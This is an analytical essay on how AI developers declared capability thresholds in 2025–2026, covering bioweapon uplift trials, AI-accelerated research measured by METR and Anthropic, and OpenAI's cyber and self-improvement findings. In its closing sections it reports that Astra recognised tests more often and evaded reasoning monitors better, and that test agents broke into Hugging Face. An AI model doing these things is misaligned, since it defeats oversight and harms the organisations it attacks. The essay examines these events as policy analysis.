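In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a trial that measured laboratory performance, which most earlier trials had left out. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on laboratory tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the whole sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

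If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people against five. By a rough calculation, numbers this small are compatible with language models having cut the completion rate by more than three-quarters or nearly tripled it. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

The researchers also pooled the results of the separate tasks, which gave them more successes to analyze. They estimated that language models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from about 0.7 to 2.6. The best guess is a modest benefit, but the results are also consistent with no benefit. Modest gains can matter if an attacker has to succeed at several tasks in a row. If the tasks were independent, a gain of 1.4 times on each of three would make success at all three 2.7 times as likely. The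 completion rates show no sign of such an effect, but with only nine completions in total, it could easily have gone undetected.

The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is most relevant to the declarations about Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. It is some evidence against large uplift from that generation of models. Anthropic might have had grounds to withdraw its declaration if it had announced in May 2025 that a laboratory result like this would lead it to do so. But its limit of 2.8 was for written plans, and nobody had agreed on a limit for laboratory work.

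The trial settles very little about later models. A model from 2026 may give better advice, notice more of a user's mistakes, or require less skill to use. People have also had more practice using such models. But if novices fail mainly because they lack manual skill, better advice may hardly help. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with newer models to find out, and no one seems to have published such a trial.

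### One missing step

To make and use a biological weapon, an attacker has to succeed at every step. According to an argument from June 2026, this biases developers towards "not crossed" when they define a threshold by the end result. A developer needs evidence that the model helps with nearly the whole process to declare a crossing, but can deny one by pointing to a single step where the model fails or the evidence is missing. Since nobody can ethically test the whole process, some step will always be uncertain, and a developer can repeatedly conclude "not crossed" in good faith.

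The argument is partly right about the risk. Suppose a project has five independent steps and a team has a 50% chance of completing each. Its chance of completing all five is about 3%. If a model raises the chance to 80% on four steps and doesn't help with the fifth, the overall chance rises more than sixfold, to about 20%. A developer that cited the fifth step as proof of safety would be badly wrong. But if the chance of completing the fifth step were only one in 1,000, the model would raise the overall chance by the same factor, to only about 0.04%. So a step the model doesn't help with is a good reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed the threshold only if nearly every team would fail at that step.

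Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, for novel weapons, is a good test of the argument, and the February 2026 results for Opus 4.6 already fit the pattern. The model scored 60% on questions about unusual biological engineering, against 14% for people with doctorates. On six computational biology tasks, it passed the lower of two limits on all six and the upper limit on three. Opus 4 had been clearly below the lower limit on four of them. Opus 4.6 also beat human experts at puzzles in biological data.

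Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model could not provide the kind of help with novel weapons that the threshold describes. The strongest evidence came from tests with people. When experts with doctorates used a model to plan a difficult virology procedure, their plans contained an average of 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic counted 1.8 or more as ruling out that the threshold had been crossed. Red-teamers found the model fast and knowledgeable, but poor at telling promising ideas from implausible ones. The verdict did depend on the model's shortcomings, but the gap between 5.6 and 1.8 is large, and the plans had serious errors throughout rather than one awkward step.

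Mythos 5 is a better example for the critics. Anthropic stated in June 2026 that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still found that it fell short of CB-2. Both can be true, because CB-2 concerns replacing rare expertise, and a model can speed up a team of experts without replacing any of them. But this means that a finding that a model falls short of CB-2 gives the public little idea of how much danger the model adds.

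Anthropic introduced protections against both kinds of weapon anyway. Critics object that a developer doing this is acting at its own discretion, not on a trigger it committed to beforehand. The objection is only partly fair to Anthropic. In February it had promised to extend its protections to the most likely routes to novel weapons, but it had not said what evidence would require stronger protections.

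For Mythos 5.1, outsiders checked the finding. An independent review of the published evidence agreed that the model probably hadn't crossed CB-2. This counts against the idea that "not crossed" was simply the convenient answer, since the reviewers weren't defending their own product. However, they had only the evidence that Anthropic had chosen to publish, and they found several weaknesses in it:

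- The verdict depended mostly on human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three of them assessed chemical weapons.
- On one automated task, designing RNA sequences, human participants may have had two to ten times the resources that the model had. With a bigger budget, the model might have scored higher.
- Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for CB-2 since late May.
- It gave outside evaluators a near-final version of the model to test for other risks, but disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological ones.

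The first two weaknesses directly affect the argument about missing steps, because Anthropic might not have found the same abilities missing with one or two different experts or a bigger budget for the model.

### Intermediate warning levels

The proposed remedy keeps CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adds warning levels between them. Each level would concern one bottleneck, such as how long an expert takes to complete a difficult piece of planning or how often a person has to correct the model. A developer would commit in advance to the result that triggers each level and the safeguards that follow. Once a level is triggered, the developer would have to justify not strengthening its safeguards, so gaps in the evidence would no longer be a reason to do nothing.

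The proposal doesn't define any levels, but the trial with an average of 5.6 critical failures shows how they might work. As a hypothetical example, Anthropic could have announced that it would tighten access when the average fell to 4 and bring in an outside review when it fell to 3. Opus 4.6 would have triggered neither step. A later model with an average of 3.5 would still be well short of CB-2, but users would face tighter access, and outsiders would know why from the earlier announcement.

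Staged declaration fits the way biological danger probably grows. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio expects risky capability to emerge along a spectrum of uplift rather than at a single clear line. SecureBio helps to build the tests that would measure this capability, so it has some interest in more testing, but its reasoning is plausible. An attacker still has to obtain materials and work in a laboratory, and models can make each of those tasks gradually easier.

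The most obvious objection is over-claiming. A developer would announce more crossings on partial evidence, and people might hear "level 2 of 4" as "halfway to a weapon". Under the proposal, a developer that declares a warning level is making a smaller claim. A trial can establish that experts now finish a task in half the time, and this may be true even if the model never helps anyone make a weapon. The announcement would have to state the smaller claim plainly, as forecasters do when they label a tornado warning "radar indicated".

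Choosing the levels is harder. Experts disagree about which bottlenecks matter, especially about hands-on skill, so a developer could pick a bottleneck that turns out to be irrelevant. Levels also become outdated. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on the virology troubleshooting questions, so every top model since would have crossed a level set at the experts' score. A developer that chooses its own levels can also set them too high for its next model to reach.

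Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the danger. SecureBio found that some newer models score lower than their predecessors on its index of biological capabilities because they refuse more of the questions. Anthropic removed some dangerous material from its training data, which lowered the abilities of Opus 4.6, but it acknowledges that a capable person who stole the model might restore them with further training. A developer would therefore have to test a version without safeguards, ideally one it had tried to retrain, before relying on a level.

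Another difficulty is that a public list of bottlenecks, showing which ones AI has eased, would help an attacker. Anthropic already withholds some of its biological limits and results for this reason, though it shares them with its outside testers. A developer could give such testers the sensitive thresholds before a model is ready, then publish only that the model had triggered one. The public would have to trust the testers, but would no longer depend entirely on the developer.

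A rule-out standard would be a simpler way to correct the bias. Anthropic put safeguards on Opus 4 because of such a standard, even though that threshold was also defined by an end result and every participant in the uplift trial had made a critical mistake. But under a rule-out standard, safeguards are either on or off, and once they are on, the developer has little reason to keep measuring, as the history of Opus 4 shows. With warning levels, it would have a reason to continue, because the next result could still change what it has to do.

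## Research-automation thresholds: staff surveys, usage records and trends

Research-automation thresholds concern what a model does for the company that built it, unlike biological thresholds, which concern what a model lets its users do. If AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, each model helps produce the next one sooner, and the company has less time to check a model before using it to help build its successor. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, also describes a broader worry, that AI could speed up large research teams in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons enough to disrupt the global balance of power.

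To measure AI's effect on the pace of research directly, a company would have to split itself in two, make one half work without AI for a year, and compare the models each half produced. No company will do that while competing with others. Testing the model alone is not a substitute, because the pace of research also depends on computing power, how long training runs take, and how well people choose what to try. Developers therefore combine several kinds of indirect evidence.

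### What counts as crossing

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

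METR, the independent evaluation group, calls this Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by the time Anthropic reaches it, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Full automation, which version 3.1 of the policy defined as replacing Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, is further off.

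OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines its self-improvement thresholds in different units. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. The signs of that would be either an agent better than human research scientists or a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

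### Task suites

In 2025, Anthropic used software tasks to rule out that its models had reached its research thresholds, but those tasks are too easy for its newer models. Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 Risk Report that its clearest evaluations had saturated, so they no longer registered capability gains, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

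A test suite is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that the remaining differences between them are mostly chance. If a model solves 39 of 40 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 87% to almost 100%, so a model that fails one task in eight could get the same score as one that almost never fails. A saturated suite can no longer show that a model is below the threshold. Even a perfect score doesn't show that the model has crossed it, because no suite covers the whole job of a researcher.

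Writing harder tasks is slow and expensive. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' research abilities are also getting harder to measure.

Task suites can also overstate ability. Testers prefer tasks that a computer can grade, and these tend to be tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared forecasts based on such tasks with OpenAI's data on real internal research tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam had little or no comparable data from Anthropic, because Anthropic hasn't released it in the same detail.

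### Staff surveys and METR's first review

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used the model.

In its May *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think Anthropic had shown it. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and answer options, and wanted Anthropic to frame the questions differently. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could replace researchers.

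METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, namely METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. The lack of reports is decent evidence about a publicly available model, because somebody would probably have noticed. It isn't evidence about unreleased models, and by the autumn Anthropic's unreleased models had become the main concern.

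Even better-designed surveys would rely on people to answer complex quantitative questions, which they struggle to do accurately. METR (2026), which reports a survey on AI use, considers this the most severe problem with surveys, though it still finds them useful. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The 2026 survey asked separately how much faster people worked and how much more value they produced. The two can differ because someone who makes a chart ten times faster with AI might not have made it at all without AI.

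In the latest informal Slack polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

A 12-fold gain for researchers wouldn't make models improve 12 times as fast. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute, and AI research speeds up only the algorithms, according to Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment. To double the overall pace, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the required increase in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms.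 Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for that speed-up, which requires 4 to 9 times the labour. Since the easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, doubling the overall pace today may take about 10 times the labour.

A simple version of this model can convert survey answers into an overall pace. On Anthropic's earlier estimates of yearly growth (4.2-fold from compute, 2.8-fold from algorithms), compute accounts for 58% of progress and algorithms for 42%, measured as growth rates. The new pace is therefore 0.58 plus 0.42 times the square root of the gain in labour. (This ignores the shortage of easy ideas.)

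| Research labour multiplied by | Pace of progress multiplied by | Where the labour figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | One assistant per researcher, as at OpenAI's High level, if each assistant doubles a researcher's output |
| 3 | 1.3 | Anthropic's latest staff figure, if staff overstate it fourfold |
| 6 | 1.6 | Anthropic staff on Mythos 5 |
| 12 | 2.0 | Anthropic staff on the newest internal model |
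| 110 | 5.0 | The labour needed for OpenAI's fivefold speed-up |

Taken at face value, the staff's 12-fold figure puts Anthropic almost exactly at its threshold. If staff overstate their gains fourfold, the company is well below it. The result is just as sensitive to the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour carries 30% of the weight, a 12-fold gain multiplies the pace by only 1.5, while at 70% the pace roughly triples. Cotra is right that the staff's figure is consistent with a doubling, but it is also consistent with several other results, depending on the model's assumptions.

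### Code and the automation index

Usage records show what staff and models do, without relying on self-assessment. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. It warned that this figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to work out what the eightfold figure implied. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and ran several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

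Most of the dispute will probably be about code quality. Suppose that coding and all other work contribute equally to a researcher's output, so that output rises with the square root of useful code. Eight times as much useful code then gives 2.8 times the output. If half of today's code is padding, useful code has grown only fourfold and output doubles. According to the table above, even a 2.8-fold increase would raise the overall pace by less than a third.

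In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It rates internal records such as Slack messages on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that work at this level rose from under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 (AI does large parts of a task under close direction) or above, and none was at AL5.

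Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such an index and that AI systems help to judge AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A model that overrates its own contribution would raise the score.

The index also measures a share of work, not its speed or value. A company with 100 research tasks a month could reach 26% by adding 35 for Claude to lead, while people went on leading the original 100. If the added tasks were minor, research would hardly speed up. The index could also miss a doubling of pace, if people still led every task but finished each one in half the time. It is therefore better evidence about full automation than about a doubling of pace. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures and concluded that near-full automation was plausible by the end of 2027. The rise he extrapolated covers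 only about six months, and the last tasks to automate may be the hardest.

### Breaks in the capability trend

The most direct evidence for a doubling is that the models are improving faster. Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the composite of benchmark results described earlier. METR found that these scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026.

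One unusually good model isn't enough to show a break in the trend. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of about 13.6 points a year, or roughly five months ahead of the trend. But Opus 4.7 was then back on the old trend, within the margin of error. With public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the slope hadn't changed. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule this out. If so, only the company and its invited guests can see the evidence that would trigger a declaration.

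METR also had to find out what caused the break. Its best guess, according to Rodriguez, is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the break. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

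The 1.9 is close enough to 2 that small choices decide the verdict:

- The threshold compares today's pace with a time when AI contributed little. If AI had already raised the pace by 10% before October 2025, the true ratio would be about 2.1.
- If AI caused only 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. On Cotra's reading of the policy this doesn't matter, because the whole speed-up counts if AI plausibly explains it. Someone who wanted AI alone to double the pace would say that Anthropic had not crossed.
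- METR's estimate concerns "well-specified tasks", while the threshold concerns overall progress. If ability at messier work is growing more slowly, as Naam's figures from OpenAI suggest, the overall ratio could be lower.

A trend is also slow to respond. If a model finished training in October, its improvement came from research that people did with earlier models, so its scores reflect how useful those earlier models were. A trend trigger that waits for several results will also go off late, like the alarms in quickest change detection.

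### The August Risk Report and METR's second review

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, said its research was significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached the threshold.

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

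In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

The review was part of a larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 key staff and saw benchmark scores for internal models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. The main estimates from this period are similar.

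| Pace compared with before | Who estimated it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Anthropic, public August report | Models of July |
| Just below 2, possibly above | Anthropic, private August report | Models of July |
| 1.97 | METR | One indicator in the private report |
| At least 1.5 | Anthropic, system card for Opus 5.5 | September estimate |
| About 1.7 | Anthropic, system card for a Haiku model | Index scores without the newest internal models |
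| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | METR | Index scores with three unreleased models |
| About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) | METR | All its evidence, as of October |

Mowshowitz notes that METR's team did not foresee substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. So METR was probably not just confirming what it already believed. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data arrived, and it isn't confident that it found them all.

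Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied the same day. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy. The same week, Anthropic told investors in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who hadn't seen the unredacted assessment, concluded that the company had already crossed it. Anthropic later judged that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold.

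McCandlish also defended the redactions, which had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster and so increase the danger that METR was warning about. This is a good reason to withhold research methods, but a weaker one to withhold an estimate of the pace, since competitors can't copy an estimate. The private version of the August report included such an estimate, and the public version left it out.

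Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR did publish a conclusion unwelcome to Anthropic, and it had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. But it couldn't show its evidence, and it could lose access next time.

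### How they could agree on the risk and differ on the crossing

Anthropic and METR were working from nearly the same number, a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic publicly reported the more likely outcome, that it had not crossed the threshold, while METR said a crossing was plausible. Both could say so honestly, but in the terms used earlier, Anthropic declared "not crossed" on evidence that fitted "cannot be ruled out".

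As Cotra summarises it, the policy doesn't specify how sure Anthropic must be that the pace has doubled, but AI need only be a plausible cause of the doubling. If plausibility were also enough for the doubling itself, what Anthropic wrote in the private report would have counted as a declaration.

Their agreement that the risk was low is not very surprising, because models are meant to reach an early-warning threshold while the risk is still small. METR also had reasons besides the ratio for thinking the risk low: people still directed the research, most of the speed-up came from AI assistance rather than autonomous work, and, according to McCandlish's summary of METR's findings, AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

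A rule for this kind of disagreement must first set a standard of proof. If we treat METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a probability distribution, there is roughly a 40% chance that the pace had at least doubled by October. That is too low for a declaration if a crossing must be more likely than not. In the earlier invented example, a 40% chance justified provisional measures but not full ones. If the standard instead requires Anthropic to rule out a crossing, it would have to treat the threshold as crossed.

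The width of the interval also matters. Suppose a company may confirm a crossing only when the whole 95% interval is above 2, and may rule one out only when the whole interval is below 2. If future estimates have the same relative uncertainty as METR's, the company would need an estimate of about 2.5 to confirm a crossing and one below about 1.4 to rule it out. Every estimate in the table above falls between those levels. "Cannot be ruled out" will therefore be the usual result for such a threshold for some time, so the rule has to specify what happens in that case.

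One reasonable default is to treat the threshold as crossed whenever the company or an outside reviewer with full access finds a crossing plausible. This would give reviewers considerable power, and an overcautious one could cause false alarms. A false alarm would impose a moderate burden, because the measures are mostly security and monitoring, which a company this close to the threshold should be building anyway. Anthropic was already doing some of this in August, when an automated monitor checked every action of about 30,000 agents on its most-used internal platform and blocked about one action in 47,000.

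The rule would also need to specify the index, the baseline period and the cut-off date for evidence. Two of METR's three unreleased models finished training after 15 July, so part of what it knew in November was hindsight. The 1.97 figure wasn't hindsight, because it came from the private August report. If both sides recorded their estimates using only what was available on the cut-off date, nobody could mistake hindsight for a disagreement about the evidence.

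The decision needs a deadline. METR published its view of the July models 113 days after the cut-off date. If capabilities were improving at twice the old rate, the company made more than seven months of progress at the old pace in that time, and a safety buffer that would once have lasted a year would last six months. When The Next Web covered the August report, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of it. If such a review had a fixed date, it wouldn't depend on anyone requesting it.

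### OpenAI's finding on GPT-6.2

OpenAI declared outright that GPT-6.2 Astra, but not Sol, meets its High threshold for self-improvement. In the November 2026 system card, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI described Astra as the first such model it was releasing outside the company, so an internal model could have reached High earlier.

This doesn't show that OpenAI's models are ahead of Anthropic's, because OpenAI's High threshold is much lower than Anthropic's. In the simple model above, giving each researcher an assistant who doubles their output speeds up progress by only about 17%, whereas Anthropic's threshold requires a 100% speedup. If the Anthropic staff's reports are even roughly right, the company's internal models would have met OpenAI's High threshold well before they came near Anthropic's own. OpenAI's Critical threshold is much more demanding than either.

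OpenAI's threshold also applies to a single model, so the company can reach different conclusions about two models released together. A doubling of pace is a change across the whole company. It may come from several models, better tools and new habits at once, and no test of Astra or Sol alone could detect it.

The system card includes a capability trend based on the OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's version of an index that Anthropic also adapted. Scores from the two companies' indices aren't comparable, but the ratio of each company's recent growth to its earlier growth is easier to compare if both use the same baseline period and include their unreleased models. A shared trigger could use that ratio, but only if outsiders could check the scores.

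After its finding, OpenAI strengthened its monitoring of the models and its checks on whether they behave as intended. But the card also reports that Astra, the first model to require these safeguards for self-improvement, showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its step-by-step reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor.

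## Cyber thresholds: the Astra declaration of August and September 2026

Astra seems to be the only AI model whose developer publicly said it might have crossed a capability threshold and later confirmed that it had. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm this, whereas the question about Claude Opus 4 was still open after nine months. One reason OpenAI could confirm it faster is that evaluators can test dangerous cyber abilities directly. They can let a model attack a real web browser on an isolated computer and see whether it gets in, but they can't let a novice grow a pathogen.

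### GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026

OpenAI made its first provisional declaration about cyberattacks six months before Astra. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as having reached the High level. A model at that level removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in real attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this but couldn't rule it out.

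OpenAI based the rating on three "canary thresholds", which are minimum scores on three tests. The first test consists of puzzles from professional security competitions, the second of flawed web applications, and the third of multi-step attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for High, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice and stop an attack. Every earlier model had missed at least one threshold.

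GPT-5.3-Codex clearly outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on only one of the three tests. It succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 network scenarios, compared with 8 for the older model. The two models did equally well on the puzzles, and on the web applications GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 web challenges three times each, so the difference is about three runs out of 102. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model wasn't consistent enough, which is what the web test measures. If that test decided the newer model's higher rating, the decision was based on a difference of about three runs.

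Irregular, an outside security laboratory, also found little sign of a jump in capability. GPT-5.3-Codex had average success rates of 86% on network attacks, 72% on finding and exploiting flaws, and 53% on evading detection, compared with 100%, 80% and 53% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older model that OpenAI had not rated High. The comparison is rough because Irregular ran the two models with different supporting software. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed all of Irregular's longer attack scenarios. These results fit the claim that High capability "cannot be ruled out" much better than the claim that the threshold was "crossed".

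OpenAI's chief executive nevertheless announced the model as the company's first that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) printed his post alongside the company's more careful statement, but anyone who saw only the post would have thought OpenAI had found that the model reached the High threshold, when the company was treating it as High as a precaution.

The declaration disrupted users fairly little. OpenAI rerouted suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model, and expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic (*Cyber Safety*). But the monitor that triggered the rerouting was imprecise. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, only 24% of the model responses it flagged were ones OpenAI wanted to catch. That is a false alarm ratio of 76%, slightly worse than for US tornado warnings, though the ratio in ordinary traffic could be quite different. OpenAI also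 acknowledged that reviewers may take longer to find a real attacker when they have to read many false positives, so false alarms can also cause misses.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed or withdrawn the February declaration. By September it had retired the puzzles and the web test because newer models did too well on them.

### Astra's evidence, stage by stage

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August, after a few days of tests, and published it the next day. The company said it could not rule out the Critical level, citing preliminary evaluations and expert assessments, but gave no scores. On 1 September it said Astra met the threshold. It released the model two days later, along with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the tests in more detail.

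| Evidence | Published | Result | How it bears on the Critical definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary tests and expert assessments | 7 August | Strong performance, without figures | Outsiders can't judge it |
| ExploitBench: 41 known flaws in a browser component | 1 September | 100% | Weakly, because the flaws were already public |
| 20 newer flaws in the same component | 1 September | Much better than GPT-5.6 Sol; Astra also found two unknown flaws | Partly |
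| Expert-led test on a hardened browser | 1 and 3 September | Working attack on the official release after 41 hours | Directly |
| Expert-led test on a hardened operating system | 1 and 3 September | Working attack within 12 hours | Directly |
| Irregular's tests on real software and hardware | 3 September | 86 of 226 challenges solved, but no fully hardened target breached | Directly, and partly against |

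The perfect score is among the least informative results because Astra's training data may have included descriptions of the old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI accepted that such contamination may have inflated the score, so it built the set of 20 from flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff.

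A model meets the Critical definition if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. The second is to plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. A hardened system is one with extra protections against attack.

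The expert-led tests match the first condition best. The software was real and widely used, the flaws were unknown, and the experts supervised Astra without giving it any ideas or directing its research. Astra first succeeded against the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the usual protections, which made it a weaker target than the definition requires. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded 12 hours later.

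The requirement of "many" systems is harder to meet. OpenAI reported success against one browser and one operating system, and didn't say how many targets it had tried. Even if it tried only those two, and they were drawn at random from a larger pool of hardened systems, the 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate across that pool would be only about 22%. Any unreported failures would lower that bound.

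In Irregular's tests, Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, and solved 86 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it breached no fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These failures don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's results, because OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular kept it off the public internet. The two companies may also have defined "hardened" differently.

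The closest evidence for the second condition comes from Irregular's set of ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine of them at least once and had an average success rate of 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved six, and GPT-5.3-Codex none. The results show rapid progress but don't establish that Astra met the condition, because OpenAI didn't describe the targets as hardened.

The evidence makes OpenAI's finding reasonable but doesn't prove it. One set of tests shows success against hardened systems and another shows success against many systems. OpenAI had to judge that the two together were enough for the finding, which required much more evidence than the provisional declaration had.

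### Outside checks and later models

No outside body seems to have published a verdict on whether Astra met the Critical definition. On 7 August OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and AI safety organisations on testing the model. Irregular measured the model's abilities, but OpenAI decided what the results meant for the rating, and its leadership decided that the safeguards were good enough for release.

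An outside check would have been useful even though OpenAI reached the more cautious conclusion, because a declaration also advertises the model, and a company might prefer declaring early to facing a dispute after release. Irregular could have applied the written definition to its own results and published its answer, even if that answer was "not shown".

By November, the GPT-6.2 system card, quoted by thezvi, rated both of its models Critical for cybersecurity. Two months earlier, OpenAI had rated the smaller model's predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, only High. A developer's cheaper model may therefore reach the same level only a couple of months after its largest model is found to have reached it.

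The summaries of the two system cards also show how a provisional finding can lose its qualification. In the summary of its September card, OpenAI wrote that Astra "reaches" the High level for biology and chemistry. In the detailed assessment, OpenAI said that it should treat the model as High as a precaution and that laboratory studies might change this conclusion. The November summary also says without qualification that the models meet the High threshold. Someone who read only the summaries would not know that the biological rating was a precaution, while the cyber rating was based on successful attacks.

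### What the measures cost

OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra because of two events. In July, AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says Astra had no part in that attack. In August, OpenAI made its provisional declaration about Astra. The table separates the effects of the two events as far as OpenAI's statements allow.

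| Measure | Main cause | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in certain frontier training, including some for Astra | Hugging Face incident | OpenAI |
| Hold on larger training runs for future versions of Astra, with the main one restarting on 28 August | Hugging Face incident | OpenAI |
| Pause of internal Astra work that didn't meet the new security rules | Provisional declaration | OpenAI |
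| Encryption of Astra's files and monitoring of all its agentic work | Provisional declaration, building on changes after the incident | OpenAI |
| Release several weeks late | Both | OpenAI and its customers |
| Advanced cyber abilities only for a small group of testers | The Critical finding | Other security workers |
| Monitoring that can stop customers' tasks | Both | Customers |

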